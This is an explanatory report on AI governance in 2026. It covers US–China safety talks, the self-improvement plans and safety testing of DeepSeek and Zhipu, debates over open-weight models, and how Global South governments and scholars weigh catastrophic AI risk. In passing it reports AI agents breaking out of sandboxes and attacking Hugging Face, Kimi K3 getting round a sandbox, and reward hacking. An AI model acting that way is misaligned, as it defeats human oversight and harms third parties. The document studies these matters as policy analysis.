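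On 10 November, Bessent said he wanted to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to create a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the channel agreed in September was operating. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term Trump prefers to "AI". The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese ministry continued to write "AI".

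On 16 November, the day Qiushi published its warning, the US Commerce Department tightened export controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. Three days later Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI and did not mention chips. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Bessent said they had agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, which extends the 2024 idea beyond nuclear weapons.

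No published text shows what the guardrails are. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said before the meeting that an arms-control treaty for AI was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Kimmel recalled that earlier talks had turned into exchanges of grievances, and the new chip rules gave both sides plenty to raise. The two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

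## Chinese AI companies

Officials who want to govern AI while developing it leave many decisions to AI companies. In July 2026, detailed accounts appeared of what the founders of DeepSeek and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) are trying to build. Both expect AI to take over part of its own development.

### DeepSeek and Zhipu on self-improvement

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, described his plans to investors at a four-hour meeting, and a transcript leaked in late July. EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026) dates the meeting to May and notes that DeepSeek has not officially confirmed the transcript, so it may not be accurate.

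Liang told the investors that DeepSeek's only aim is AGI, and that it turns down popular work such as video generation to improve its chances. He described the path to AGI as a staircase. In 2025 models learned to reason through a problem in steps before answering, and in 2026 they became agents. The next step is continual learning, in which a model learns on the job as an employee does, instead of needing all the background again for each task. After that, a model "can develop the next version by itself", according to ifeng's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). The last step is robots. Another ifeng article, *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), reports that he calls the whole process a "gradual singularity".

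This is the same loop as I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, except that Liang expects it to be gradual. A shortage of hardware might keep it that way. Liang believes that bigger models are better and says DeepSeek trains at its present size only because it lacks the chips to go further. A model that could design its successor would still have to wait for those chips. But this limit depends on chip supply, not on a decision by anyone at DeepSeek to slow down.

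ifeng's six-point summary of the meeting covers vision, restraint, openness, the AGI staircase, computing power and the future of the industry, but not safety. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, credits both Liang and Zhipu's founder with emphasising safety evaluation and responsible deployment. The leaked remarks give that little support in Liang's case. His research gives more. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a DeepSeek paper, with Liang among its authors, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". In October 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also covered DeepSeek's work against reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. DeepSeek seems to treat misbehaving agents as a fault for engineers to fix.

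Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu and a professor at Tsinghua, signed the scientists' Venice statement in 2024. On 11 July 2026 he sent his staff a letter announcing that Zhipu would put AGI ahead of short-term profit for two years. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes him as writing, "Anything short of the summit is failure." The plan covers long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and safety controls that grow with a model's abilities.

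The third part is the most radical. OhmyNews' *즈푸 CEO의 긴급 서한, 무슨 내용이 담겼나* explains that Tang wants models to write code, prepare their own data and train themselves. Once good human data runs out, AI systems would compete to produce new knowledge, and they would rebuild their own code inside a sandbox. Tang suspects that American companies want clusters of one or two million chips for the same purpose. The plan relies heavily on the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents broke out of one that same month.

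Tang also proposes to replace safety measures added to a finished model with human ethics, social norms and national law written into the model's "value function", the part that scores how good an outcome is. He announced spending on the order of ten billion yuan on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, so that engineers can check that the values are there. OhmyNews argues that users can remove an ordinary filter by retraining a model but cannot remove values this deep. Tang has so far announced only an intention. His wording also commits the model to both human welfare and the state's laws, and a model that obeys Chinese law will not discuss some topics its users might raise. The letter therefore addresses loss of control and content control with a single measure, and the word *anquan* also covers both.

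By November, Tang was more explicit about the danger. He called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI that would also create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026) in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*.

### Tencent, Alibaba, Moonshot and Huawei

Leaders at the other large developers have said less about danger. On 10 January 2026 Tsinghua and Zhipu held a summit in Beijing, where Tang spoke alongside Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot; Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu of Tencent, a former OpenAI researcher. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) highlights the gap with the United States, business customers, and whether Chinese researchers take enough scientific risks. Yao said that people in China prefer problems already shown to be solvable, and that nobody knew how to approach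 continual learning or whether it was possible. Six months later Tang wrote that models were already solving continual learning.

Tencent's chief AI scientist has since called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea", jacquesthibs reports. The phrase may mean that the idea is obvious or that it is not alarming, but either way the subject is no longer unusual at Tencent.

Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the "type of risk" that American companies were debating. According to Thorbecke, he said that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" so that they could "also feel the risks". He added that they needed balance.

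Xu is right that researchers can't study a failure that their models are too weak to produce, but this is an odd reason to hurry. Americans have already published accounts of several failures, and a Chinese company can learn from them more easily than by repeating them. It is also not clear that China is too far behind to face the risks, since Kimi K3 got around a British sandbox in August. Thorbecke attributes a similar finding to Frontier Security, an American company. She also notes that Chinese companies put relatively more resources into agents, which have been the source of the trouble so far.

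### Do they take superintelligence seriously?

In November 2026 jacquesthibs wrote that Chinese AI companies were becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will match people but not that it will far exceed them. He called this an impression and thought opinion could shift quickly.

Graylin and colleagues found something similar in Shanghai that July. Chinese laboratories generally defined AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and treated it as one long-term goal among several. Loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. Liang's staircase fits this view, because it ends with robots that supply labour. People who expect AI to do human work very well will worry about jobs, mistakes and misuse, but will fear machines outwitting everybody only if they expect AI to keep improving after that.

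Tang's letter is an exception. He describes AGI as equal to the sum of human intelligence and able to make discoveries as original as relativity, which goes well beyond doing human work. He has also thought about superintelligence. The Hong Kong site etnet reports that he considers the move from AGI to superintelligence irreversible, and he borrows an argument from Google DeepMind that superintelligence could arrive even if no single model ever surpassed a person. If the number of human-level systems running at once grew tenfold each year, there could be 100 million of them in five years, assuming about a thousand at the start. Since they share one underlying model and can freely copy what any of them learns, together they would amount to a superintelligence. The argument has a gap, because 100 million competent workers do not necessarily add up to one genius, and some problems can't be divided.

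The claim is stronger if it is about fear rather than expectation. As The Standard and OhmyNews describe it, the plan runs safety work alongside the research and sets no point at which the research would have to stop. Tang expects superintelligence and intends to build toward it, much as the heads of the American laboratories do. On the available evidence, his position is closer to theirs than to MIRI's, and perhaps closer to theirs than to that of most of his Chinese competitors.

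In *Chinese AI*, an earlier interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Brian Tse of Concordia AI said the Chinese AI community was less interested in AGI timelines or self-improvement than in practical products that serve society's needs. That no longer describes DeepSeek or Zhipu, but it may still describe the industry as a whole, which includes hundreds of firms that build nothing at the frontier. Even Zhipu's rise came from an early bet on one application, coding tools, according to a 36Kr article that reprints Tang's letter. The article puts annualised revenue from Zhipu's model platform at 1.7 billion yuan, about sixty times the level of a year before.

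Talk of AGI also helps to raise money. Zhipu had just announced a $4 billion share sale when Tang wrote his letter, according to Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies*, and Liang was speaking to investors in a funding round. The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit* puts DeepSeek's value after that round at about $52 billion. Still, Liang told them that he would not try to maximise their returns. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* finds his conviction hard to doubt, given how much of his own fortune he has invested.

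### Promises, tests and staged releases

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance, signed a set of safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), they promised to assess models before release, keep testing them afterwards with simulated attacks and alignment checks, and fix weaknesses promptly. Five more companies signed the revised version of July 2025, which added a promise to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse.

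These pledges list types of tests but do not specify which results would require a company to act. In a frontier safety policy, which Zhang and colleagues recommend, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for, what level of ability counts as alarming, and which safeguards it will then add. A company that has just spent a great deal on a model will find reasons to release it, but that is harder to do when the model exceeds a threshold the company has published.

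Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework for managing AI risks in 2025. A model that approaches a yellow line gets more protection and oversight before work continues, and one that crosses a red line may face limits on further development or release. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to obtain and spread, and the framework lists standard sets of test questions for measuring this. The laboratory meant the framework as an example for other developers, so it does not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek.

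The laboratory is also building tools to test other developers' models, including OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks on Chinese and foreign systems. Paul Triolo, writing in Graylin and colleagues' report, considers the laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, partly because it trains large models itself and so knows where they go wrong. That also means it would be evaluating its competitors, and Triolo found little public evidence that it has legal power to examine their models before release.

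In the second half of 2026 some companies went beyond pledges. Concordia AI reported a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in September, in which the developer widens access step by step. In October it reported a new safety department at ByteDance and limits on the use of Moonshot's Kimi for cyberattacks. The Zhipu release is the clearest change, because in June the company had released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download and sell. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly also tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks, but it has not published the results.

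The large American developers publish much more, as this comparison shows.

| | Leading Chinese companies | Leading US companies |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Shared pledges to test, without thresholds | Each company's own framework, some with only vague thresholds |
| Tests for extreme risks | Some reported, few published | More published, including tests for scheming |
| Outside checks | Government assessment before launch, mostly of content | Few genuinely independent audits |
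| Legal duties | Register the model and pass a safety assessment | In California, publish and follow a framework and report serious incidents |

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) rates Anthropic's framework as comparatively detailed and its tests for autonomous research and scheming as solid. It also recommends that Anthropic reverse its retreat from an earlier commitment to pause when safeguards fall short. The institute campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, so it was likely to criticize the retreat, but the retreat does show that a voluntary threshold does little to bind a company that wants to move it. Having a framework also did not stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face.

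Law accounts for part of the difference. The institute notes that the American companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Chinese law mostly requires tests of content, and the companies comply. Several people in Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make matters worse because laboratories short of chips cut corners on testing. That is probably true to a small extent, but a company short of chips still chooses how to divide the ones it has, and Chinese developers have used enough of theirs for training to come close to the frontier.

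### Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Because companies publish so little, Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor is one of the few side-by-side tests of Chinese and American models. It gives each model a separate Risk Index for cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. Concordia AI repeats the tests to track trends.

The index must reflect safeguards as well as dangerous abilities, because the GPT and Claude families, which are among the most capable, had consistently low indices in the first report. The indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax spiked early and later declined, according to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. That is roughly what one would expect of companies that first raced to catch up and then worked on safety.

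Over the year that the first report covers, the highest index recorded for any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. These figures track the worst model so far, a record that can only rise, so they do not show that the typical model became more dangerous. For catastrophic risk, though, the worst model may matter more than the typical one, particularly if anyone can download it.

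The 2026 results are less reassuring. Safety against loss of control stagnated in the first quarter. Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform on 19 July, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the rise came soon after the new version, changes in the tests could explain some of it. They probably don't explain all of it, since the rise was so large and agents learned to break out of their sandboxes that year.

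State-affiliated testers at CAICT reached similar conclusions about misuse after testing 15 coding models in 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that two of the models were high risk, and AI Safety in China reports that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

### Open weights: safety through access, or a release nobody can undo

Most of these models have public weights, which gives their developers less control over misuse. An American company that finds criminals using its model can block their accounts or withdraw the model. Zhipu cannot do either with a copy of GLM-5.2 on someone else's computer, and the user can retrain the copy to remove its refusals.

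In his July letter, which Bloomberg saw, Tang defended openness by arguing that real security comes from wide participation, sharing and oversight, not from technological barriers. He and other Chinese sources make three arguments for openness, in different combinations. The first is that many people inspecting a model will find more of its faults than one company's staff. The second is that defenders need strong models too, as Hugging Face did in July. The third is that it would be dangerous for only a few companies to have powerful AI. Liang makes the third argument most strongly, saying that history will abandon anyone who tries to keep AI's profits to themselves. He also says that DeepSeek will not release a weaker model while keeping a stronger one, which would at least mean that outsiders know what the company has.

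Xinhua's *China's AI models bring innovation, opportunities, not threats* (2026) gives the official case for Chinese AI models. It compares building on open weights to owning a house instead of renting a room, because developers can adapt a model and store their data locally. This is a good argument about cost and independence. Xinhua also treats the wide use of Chinese models as proof that they are safe, but that doesn't follow, because people use many unsafe products.

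Chinese sources also make the case against open models. TC260's framework acknowledges that people can misuse them, and Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about such abuse in a 2025 Chinese standards roadmap. Tang's Tsinghua colleagues Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang shared that concern when they signed the London statement. Chinese developers have sometimes been careless about this risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* describes how an American developer tested an open model before releasing it, and within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

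Copies of open-weight models also spread quickly. Alibaba's Qwen has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model, turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3. If researchers discovered a dangerous flaw in V3, DeepSeek could warn people but could not fix their copies.

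The strongest objection concerns the founders' own plans. Liang says that a model will eventually develop its successor and that DeepSeek's strongest models will be open. Together, these would give a self-improving system to anyone who wanted one and rule out the shutdown that the scientists at Ditchley Park demanded. Liang would probably answer that few could run it. He told investors that he does not fear rivals deploying DeepSeek's models and worries only that they won't manage to. The safeguard would then be the scarcity of computing power, which works against a lone criminal but not against a government or a large company, and which weakens every year as chips get cheaper.

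So far the Chinese government has accepted the risk of open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not find their open distribution unacceptable. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that some analysts thought this might change as the models improved. In July the commerce ministry consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign downloads of weights, as OODA Loop's *China Weighs Tighter Export Controls on AI Models and Chips* reports. The purpose was to slow the transfer of technology abroad, and foreigners could still have used the models as a service. Such a limit protects China's position more than it protects anyone from a dangerous model, since criminals in China could still download the weights.

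China's planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems, and the standards body has begun drafting rules for how companies release and reuse open models. Kristy Loke, a researcher who contributed to Graylin and colleagues' report, expects tests before release and stricter treatment for riskier models, and sees little reason for a general ban. Staged release is a middle option. If Zhipu gives security teams a model some weeks before everyone else, they can use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it. This helps only if the defenders act quickly, and the weights still become fully public after the last stage.

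## Governments of the Global South

Most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America have no company like DeepSeek or Zhipu to regulate. They use AI built by Americans or Chinese, and any decision to slow its development would also come from abroad. So they have written mostly about how to get the electricity, computers, data and trained people a country needs to make much use of AI, and they seldom mention catastrophic risk.

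### The African Union's strategy

The African Union (AU), which has 55 member states, adopted its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. According to the strategy, African countries can neither gain much from AI nor protect themselves from it without reliable electricity, broadband, computing power, local data and skills. Internet use on the continent doubled between 2015 and 2023, but only to 40%. Buying finished systems abroad doesn't solve the problem, because they are trained on other people's data and often fit African conditions badly. The AU wants most of the investment to come from African governments and companies, so that the continent has "sovereign AI capabilities".

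The strategy lists many risks, including the water that data centres use for cooling, biased algorithms, lost jobs, election manipulation and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. It does not list loss of control or mass death. Some of the threats in its safety chapter, such as cyberattacks and failures in critical infrastructure, come from a British government paper on generative AI.

The document mentions existential risk once, in a chapter on Africa's role in global governance, where it recommends that the AU Commission lead African participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". Just before that, it complains that most international meetings on AI take place in rich countries, where travel is expensive, and that some technical discussions are inaccessible to African experts. It takes no position on how likely extinction is.

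Two less noticeable passages have more to do with catastrophe. One proposes a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to build "novel, large-scale AI systems" with significant effects on African societies. This resembles the prior approval that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly rules out for American developers, but the board would have little to review because the laboratories that might cause a catastrophe are on other continents. The other passage warns that military AI could wrongly predict a conflict and start a feedback loop in which each side goes on higher alert because the other has. Such a loop could kill a great many people even if humans never lost control of the AI.

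*Strategic paradox* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 99 African Union (AU) documents and statements from 2017 to 2024. The early ones were more enthusiastic about very powerful AI than the AU's strategy is. They called AI "the last invention of humanity", which resembles I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The early documents used the phrase mostly to promise growth, and by 2024 the AU was writing about farms, schools and clinics instead.

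The African Union (AU) described weapons in darker terms over the same years. In 2024 it stated that warring parties in Libya routinely used autonomous weapons, and that the militant group Al-Shabaab used drones to watch AU troops. It has called for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons. African governments that put building capacity first are therefore still willing to restrict a technology, even one that others build. They ask for a ban where they have already seen harm, and no AI takeover has yet occurred.

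### India, Brazil and BRICS

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the fourth summit in the series Britain began in 2023 and the first in the Global South, and the series had already dropped "safety" from its title. Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 2* (2026), a summary of one session, reports that several speakers feared AI would concentrate power and wealth in a few nations. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, argued that the future of AI could not be left to a few rich countries or billionaires, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026).

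The New Delhi summit's declaration treats safety as one of seven areas of work, alongside others such as skills, science and access to computing resources. Its main argument for secure and trustworthy AI is that people are more willing to use a technology they trust. Its language is much milder than that of the Bletchley Declaration, which India also signed and which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

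In Geneva that July, Kirti Vardhan Singh, an Indian minister of state for external affairs, named human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse as the foundations of good governance. But he also said that "we must first close the glaring capacity gaps" before developing countries can take a meaningful part in governing AI, according to The Tribune's *AI governance must preserve human oversight, uphold human rights, prevent misuse*. He wanted growth "without stifling innovation". Human oversight could guard against loss of control, but his reported remarks don't specify what the overseers should watch for.

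Brazil has been more suspicious of the companies that sell AI. According to Digital Watch's *Global Vision for AI Impact and Governance Morning Session Part 1*, Prime Minister Narendra Modi opened the leaders' session in New Delhi on an optimistic note, and the mood became more cautious when Brazil, Serbia and Estonia spoke. One of the risks raised in that part of the session was "digital domination". This is also a fear of losing control, in this case of a nation losing control to foreign companies and states. It grows as AI products improve, and aligning a model with its owner's wishes would not reduce it.

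Brazil also hosted the July 2025 summit of BRICS, the bloc named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The leaders issued a separate statement on AI governance. They wanted the United Nations at the centre, respect for each state's sovereignty, and access and capacity-building for developing countries. They also said governance should reduce AI's "potential risks". That phrase is broad enough to include extinction, but a leader could endorse it without believing extinction is possible.

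The Group of 77, a UN coalition of more than 130 developing countries, asked for much the same things in January 2026. *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) calls for financing, training and technology transfer, and does not mention safety or catastrophe. The statement is short and comes from a preparatory meeting, so the omission is weak evidence of the group's views.

There is a good argument for this order even if one worries about catastrophe. A red line against deception or cyberattacks is useful only if somebody can test whether a model has crossed it. A ministry without engineers or computers has to accept the developer's word, and it might be one of the last to find out if an AI agent attacked the national power grid. Delay also does more harm where experts are scarce. The AU has praised Promagric, a tool that diagnoses crop diseases from a photograph, and a farmer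 without an agronomist nearby has more to gain from it than one who can telephone an expert.

A government can build AI capacity, such as data centres and thousands of trained programmers, without employing anyone who can test a model for dangerous abilities. The African Union's AI strategy proposes a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, but most of its actions concern infrastructure, adoption and skills. A catastrophe that began in the United States or China would also harm countries that had no part in causing it.

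Governments could ask for both money to build capacity and limits on the frontier laboratories. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a similar bargain, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them, and in return the nuclear powers promised access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament. The African, Indian and BRICS texts contain requests for the technology but no proposals for what the frontier powers should give up.

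### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a yearly forum on AI governance by consensus, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reports delegations from 163 countries. The chairs were Egriselda López, El Salvador's UN ambassador, and Rein Tammsaar, Estonia's. According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, an automatic transcript of a press event, Tammsaar recalled Guterres telling them that, not long before, more than 100 countries had no involvement in AI affairs at all.

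Extreme risk was on the meeting's agenda, at least in general terms. UN News previewed the meeting in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), asking whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm. Guterres named safety, red lines, capacity and transparency as his priorities, according to IISD, a Canadian research institute that follows UN meetings.

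The delegates, who represented most of the world's governments, also heard from a new UN scientific panel of 40 experts, which Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry et al., 2026) reports the panel's finding that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. The panel declined to recommend any policy, but it warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

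Little of this reached the list of points the participants agreed on. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas of agreement in the chairs' summary: AI's promise for development, the divides in computing power and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need to cooperate. None concerns catastrophic risk. On the opening day, a reporter from the news agency AFP had asked the organisers what frightened them most. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, and Tammsaar both talked about children. Their answer is understandable, since children are already being harmed and no government wants to be seen defending that.

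The United States sent a working-level official, Katie Strickland, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), from the research group Digital Futures Lab, describe the Americans as absent or peripheral and object to the premise that more access to AI is always good, because it leaves out who profits.

### What the consultation measured

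Before the meeting, the chairs invited anyone to send in written views and received more than 1,500 submissions. According to the news site IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others, who included civil society, companies and academics, put safety first. The consultation can't support the conclusion that experts and citizens fear AI while governments of poor countries want more of it.

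The first difficulty is that respondents did not rank the themes. The question, which OECD (2026) reproduces in its own reply, let them select up to four that reflected their priorities "for urgent action and active engagement by your entity". A theme presumably came first because more respondents selected it. If ten governments replied, and all ten selected capacity-building and nine also selected safety, capacity-building would come first although nearly every government wanted action on both. Neither IT-Online nor Tanner and colleagues give the counts, so the gap between themes could be wide or tiny.

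Organisations were also answering about what they want to work on, which is different from what they fear. A finance ministry might be very afraid of losing control of AI and still tick capacity-building, because it can do that work and perhaps get money for it. A charity that documents surveillance would naturally tick safety or human rights.

"Safety" in the consultation was short for "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which could mean preventing a machine takeover or making sure a hospital's software works for African patients. CFG, a European think tank, said in its reply that the theme was an umbrella for several others. A vote for it therefore does not imply agreement with MIRI's view, or even with Bengio's.

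The result also doesn't compare the Global South with rich countries, because "governments" included any state that replied, from either group. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half of the written contributions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society was the largest group of contributors. Many of the people who ticked safety were therefore probably African or Asian, although this can't be confirmed because the totals for region and type of organisation are separate. If so, opinion may be divided within these countries, between ministries and campaigners or researchers, as much as between these countries and the West.

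The pattern among governments is still probably real, because everyone answered the same question and the answer matches the Group of 77's statement and Singh's speech. But the respondents were self-selected, and the result describes what they wanted the UN to do, not how likely they think a catastrophe is. There was more agreement about continuing the Dialogue, which over 500 submissions asked for. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027.

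### China's offer

China is the most active sponsor of the capacity agenda. In 2024 it and Zambia founded a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building at the UN. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that representatives of more than 70 countries and international organisations attended the group's second meeting in May 2025. That month the foreign ministry brought 37 people from 35 developing countries to Tsinghua University for a workshop of less than a week. Training about one person per country can't build much capacity, and the newsletter found few details of the wider plans.

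Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2025, and President Xi repeated the proposal at a summit of Pacific Rim leaders that autumn. The organization would coordinate development strategies, rules and technical standards, probably from a headquarters in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI, vice foreign minister Ma Zhaoxu said in September 2025 that it could complement the UN's own bodies. At the Security Council the day before, he had called for AI to stay under human control and for cooperation against terrorists who might misuse it. Michael Kratsios, a White House official, said at the same meeting that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies.

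Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish the organisation in July 2026, a respectable start for a new body but fewer than half the number that came to a meeting of the Group of Friends. Signing is a bigger commitment than attending a meeting, because it makes a government part of an institution that Beijing designed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion among policy specialists, where speakers pointed out that no Western states and few African states had joined. They thought the launch was more about appearances than clear commitments.

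They also thought that China had helped other countries more through its open models than through diplomacy. That seems right, because a university in Nairobi that downloads GLM-5.2 can use it the same day and keep it, whatever happens to relations with Beijing. For a government that puts access first, that permanence is an advantage, though it worries critics of open weights.

The American alternative is Pax Silica, an initiative led by the State Department to secure supplies of chips, minerals and AI. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama were among the states that joined in June 2026. Many members wanted to know whether they would keep their access to the best American models, because Washington had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5. This gives some support to the AU's argument for sovereign capacity, since a foreign government cannot switch off a service that runs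 in a national data centre.

### Differences within the group

Several of the same governments have also joined the discussions on extreme risk that Britain started. Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda signed the Bletchley Declaration. Brazil, India, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the countries that named experts to advise on the International AI Safety Report. India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025. Kenya joined the international network of such institutes, although it did not have one.

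This is partly due to limited resources. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* finds meaningful work on AI safety in only five African states: Kenya, Ghana, Morocco, Rwanda and South Africa. Signing the Bletchley Declaration is a poor guide to a government's domestic work on AI safety, since three of these five states did not sign it and Nigeria, which did, is not among them.

Few of these governments have chosen one side. The UN runs a network of capacity-building centres in 14 countries, and Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* lists Brazil, China, India and Kenya among them. The UN's telecommunications agency has also launched a commission that includes heads of state and the heads of American technology companies. Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

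| Country | Signed the Bletchley Declaration | Other AI ties |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Yes | UN capacity network; hosted the 2025 BRICS summit |
| Chile | Yes | Pax Silica |
| India | Yes | UN capacity network; hosted the New Delhi summit |
| Kenya | Yes | UN capacity network; network of AI safety institutes |
| Rwanda | Yes | UN capacity network; the UN agency's commission |
| El Salvador | No | Pax Silica; co-chaired the Global Dialogue |
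| Kazakhstan | No | UN capacity network; Pax Silica; the UN agency's commission |
| Zambia | No | Founded the Group of Friends with China |

Chile has signed a warning about catastrophic harm and joined an American supply-chain group whose members favour rapid growth. El Salvador joined the same group in the summer that it helped run the UN's forum. Governments that build no frontier models have good reason to accept offers from everyone, because each new tie gives them an alternative if a supplier cuts them off. Their signatures, whether on a warning or a development pact, may therefore reflect which meetings they found worth attending more than what they believe about the risk.

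## Scholars of the Global South on catastrophic risk

Governments that sign both warnings and development pacts rarely say whether they think an AI catastrophe would be their problem, but scholars have debated the question. Many of these scholars work at universities in Europe or North America, though several come from the countries they write about, so it is safer to judge their arguments than to treat them as spokespeople for those countries.

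### Vulnerability as part of the risk

Nick Bostrom and others who write about existential risk usually have in mind asteroids, nuclear war or a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control. Singh and Vale, then doctoral students at Edinburgh and Leiden, object in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* that this considers only the hazard. They wrote the paper for the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry. Drawing on earlier work by Liu, Lauta and Maas, they argue that whether a risk is existential also depends on how exposed and vulnerable people are. An earthquake that cracks walls in one city can flatten another with weaker buildings. Similarly, a moderate hazard could destroy a community that has no reserves, and several smaller hazards could do so as surely as a single large one, so AI would not need to be superintelligent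 to threaten a community's existence.

Singh and Vale give military, economic and environmental examples. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had sent autonomous weapons against retreating fighters and supply convoys. Chatbots are likely to replace call-centre workers in places like the Philippines, where the state may have little support to offer people who lose their jobs. Mining for AI hardware and the electronic waste from discarding it do the most damage where environmental agencies are weak. E-International Relations' *Tech Imperialism Reloaded* (2025) adds that more than 70% of the world's cobalt comes from the Democratic Republic of Congo, often from dangerous mines where children work. But most cobalt goes into batteries for phones and electric cars, so AI accounts for only a small part of that harm.

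These harms are serious, but in none of the examples has AI destroyed or nearly destroyed a community. Singh and Vale claim that the risks are "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those of superintelligence, but the evidence for equivalent magnitude is weak.

*Why Bangladesh could be last hurrah for Asia's development model*, Dong's March 2026 column in the South China Morning Post, strengthens their economic case. It describes how poor countries have usually grown richer. They offer cheap labour to global supply chains, wages create a tax base, and taxes pay for schools, clinics and roads, which let the country move on to better-paid work. Bangladesh did this mostly with one industry, which brings in more than 80% of its export earnings. Dong fears that AI will leave nobody with a reason to build factories in the next country.

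Bostrom's list of existential risks includes "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Singh and Vale reply that this should include a world that avoids a hostile superintelligence by accepting ecological collapse and mass misery. Such misery may not be irremediable, because Bangladesh shows that countries can escape poverty, but it is more likely to be if Dong is right that this escape route is closing.

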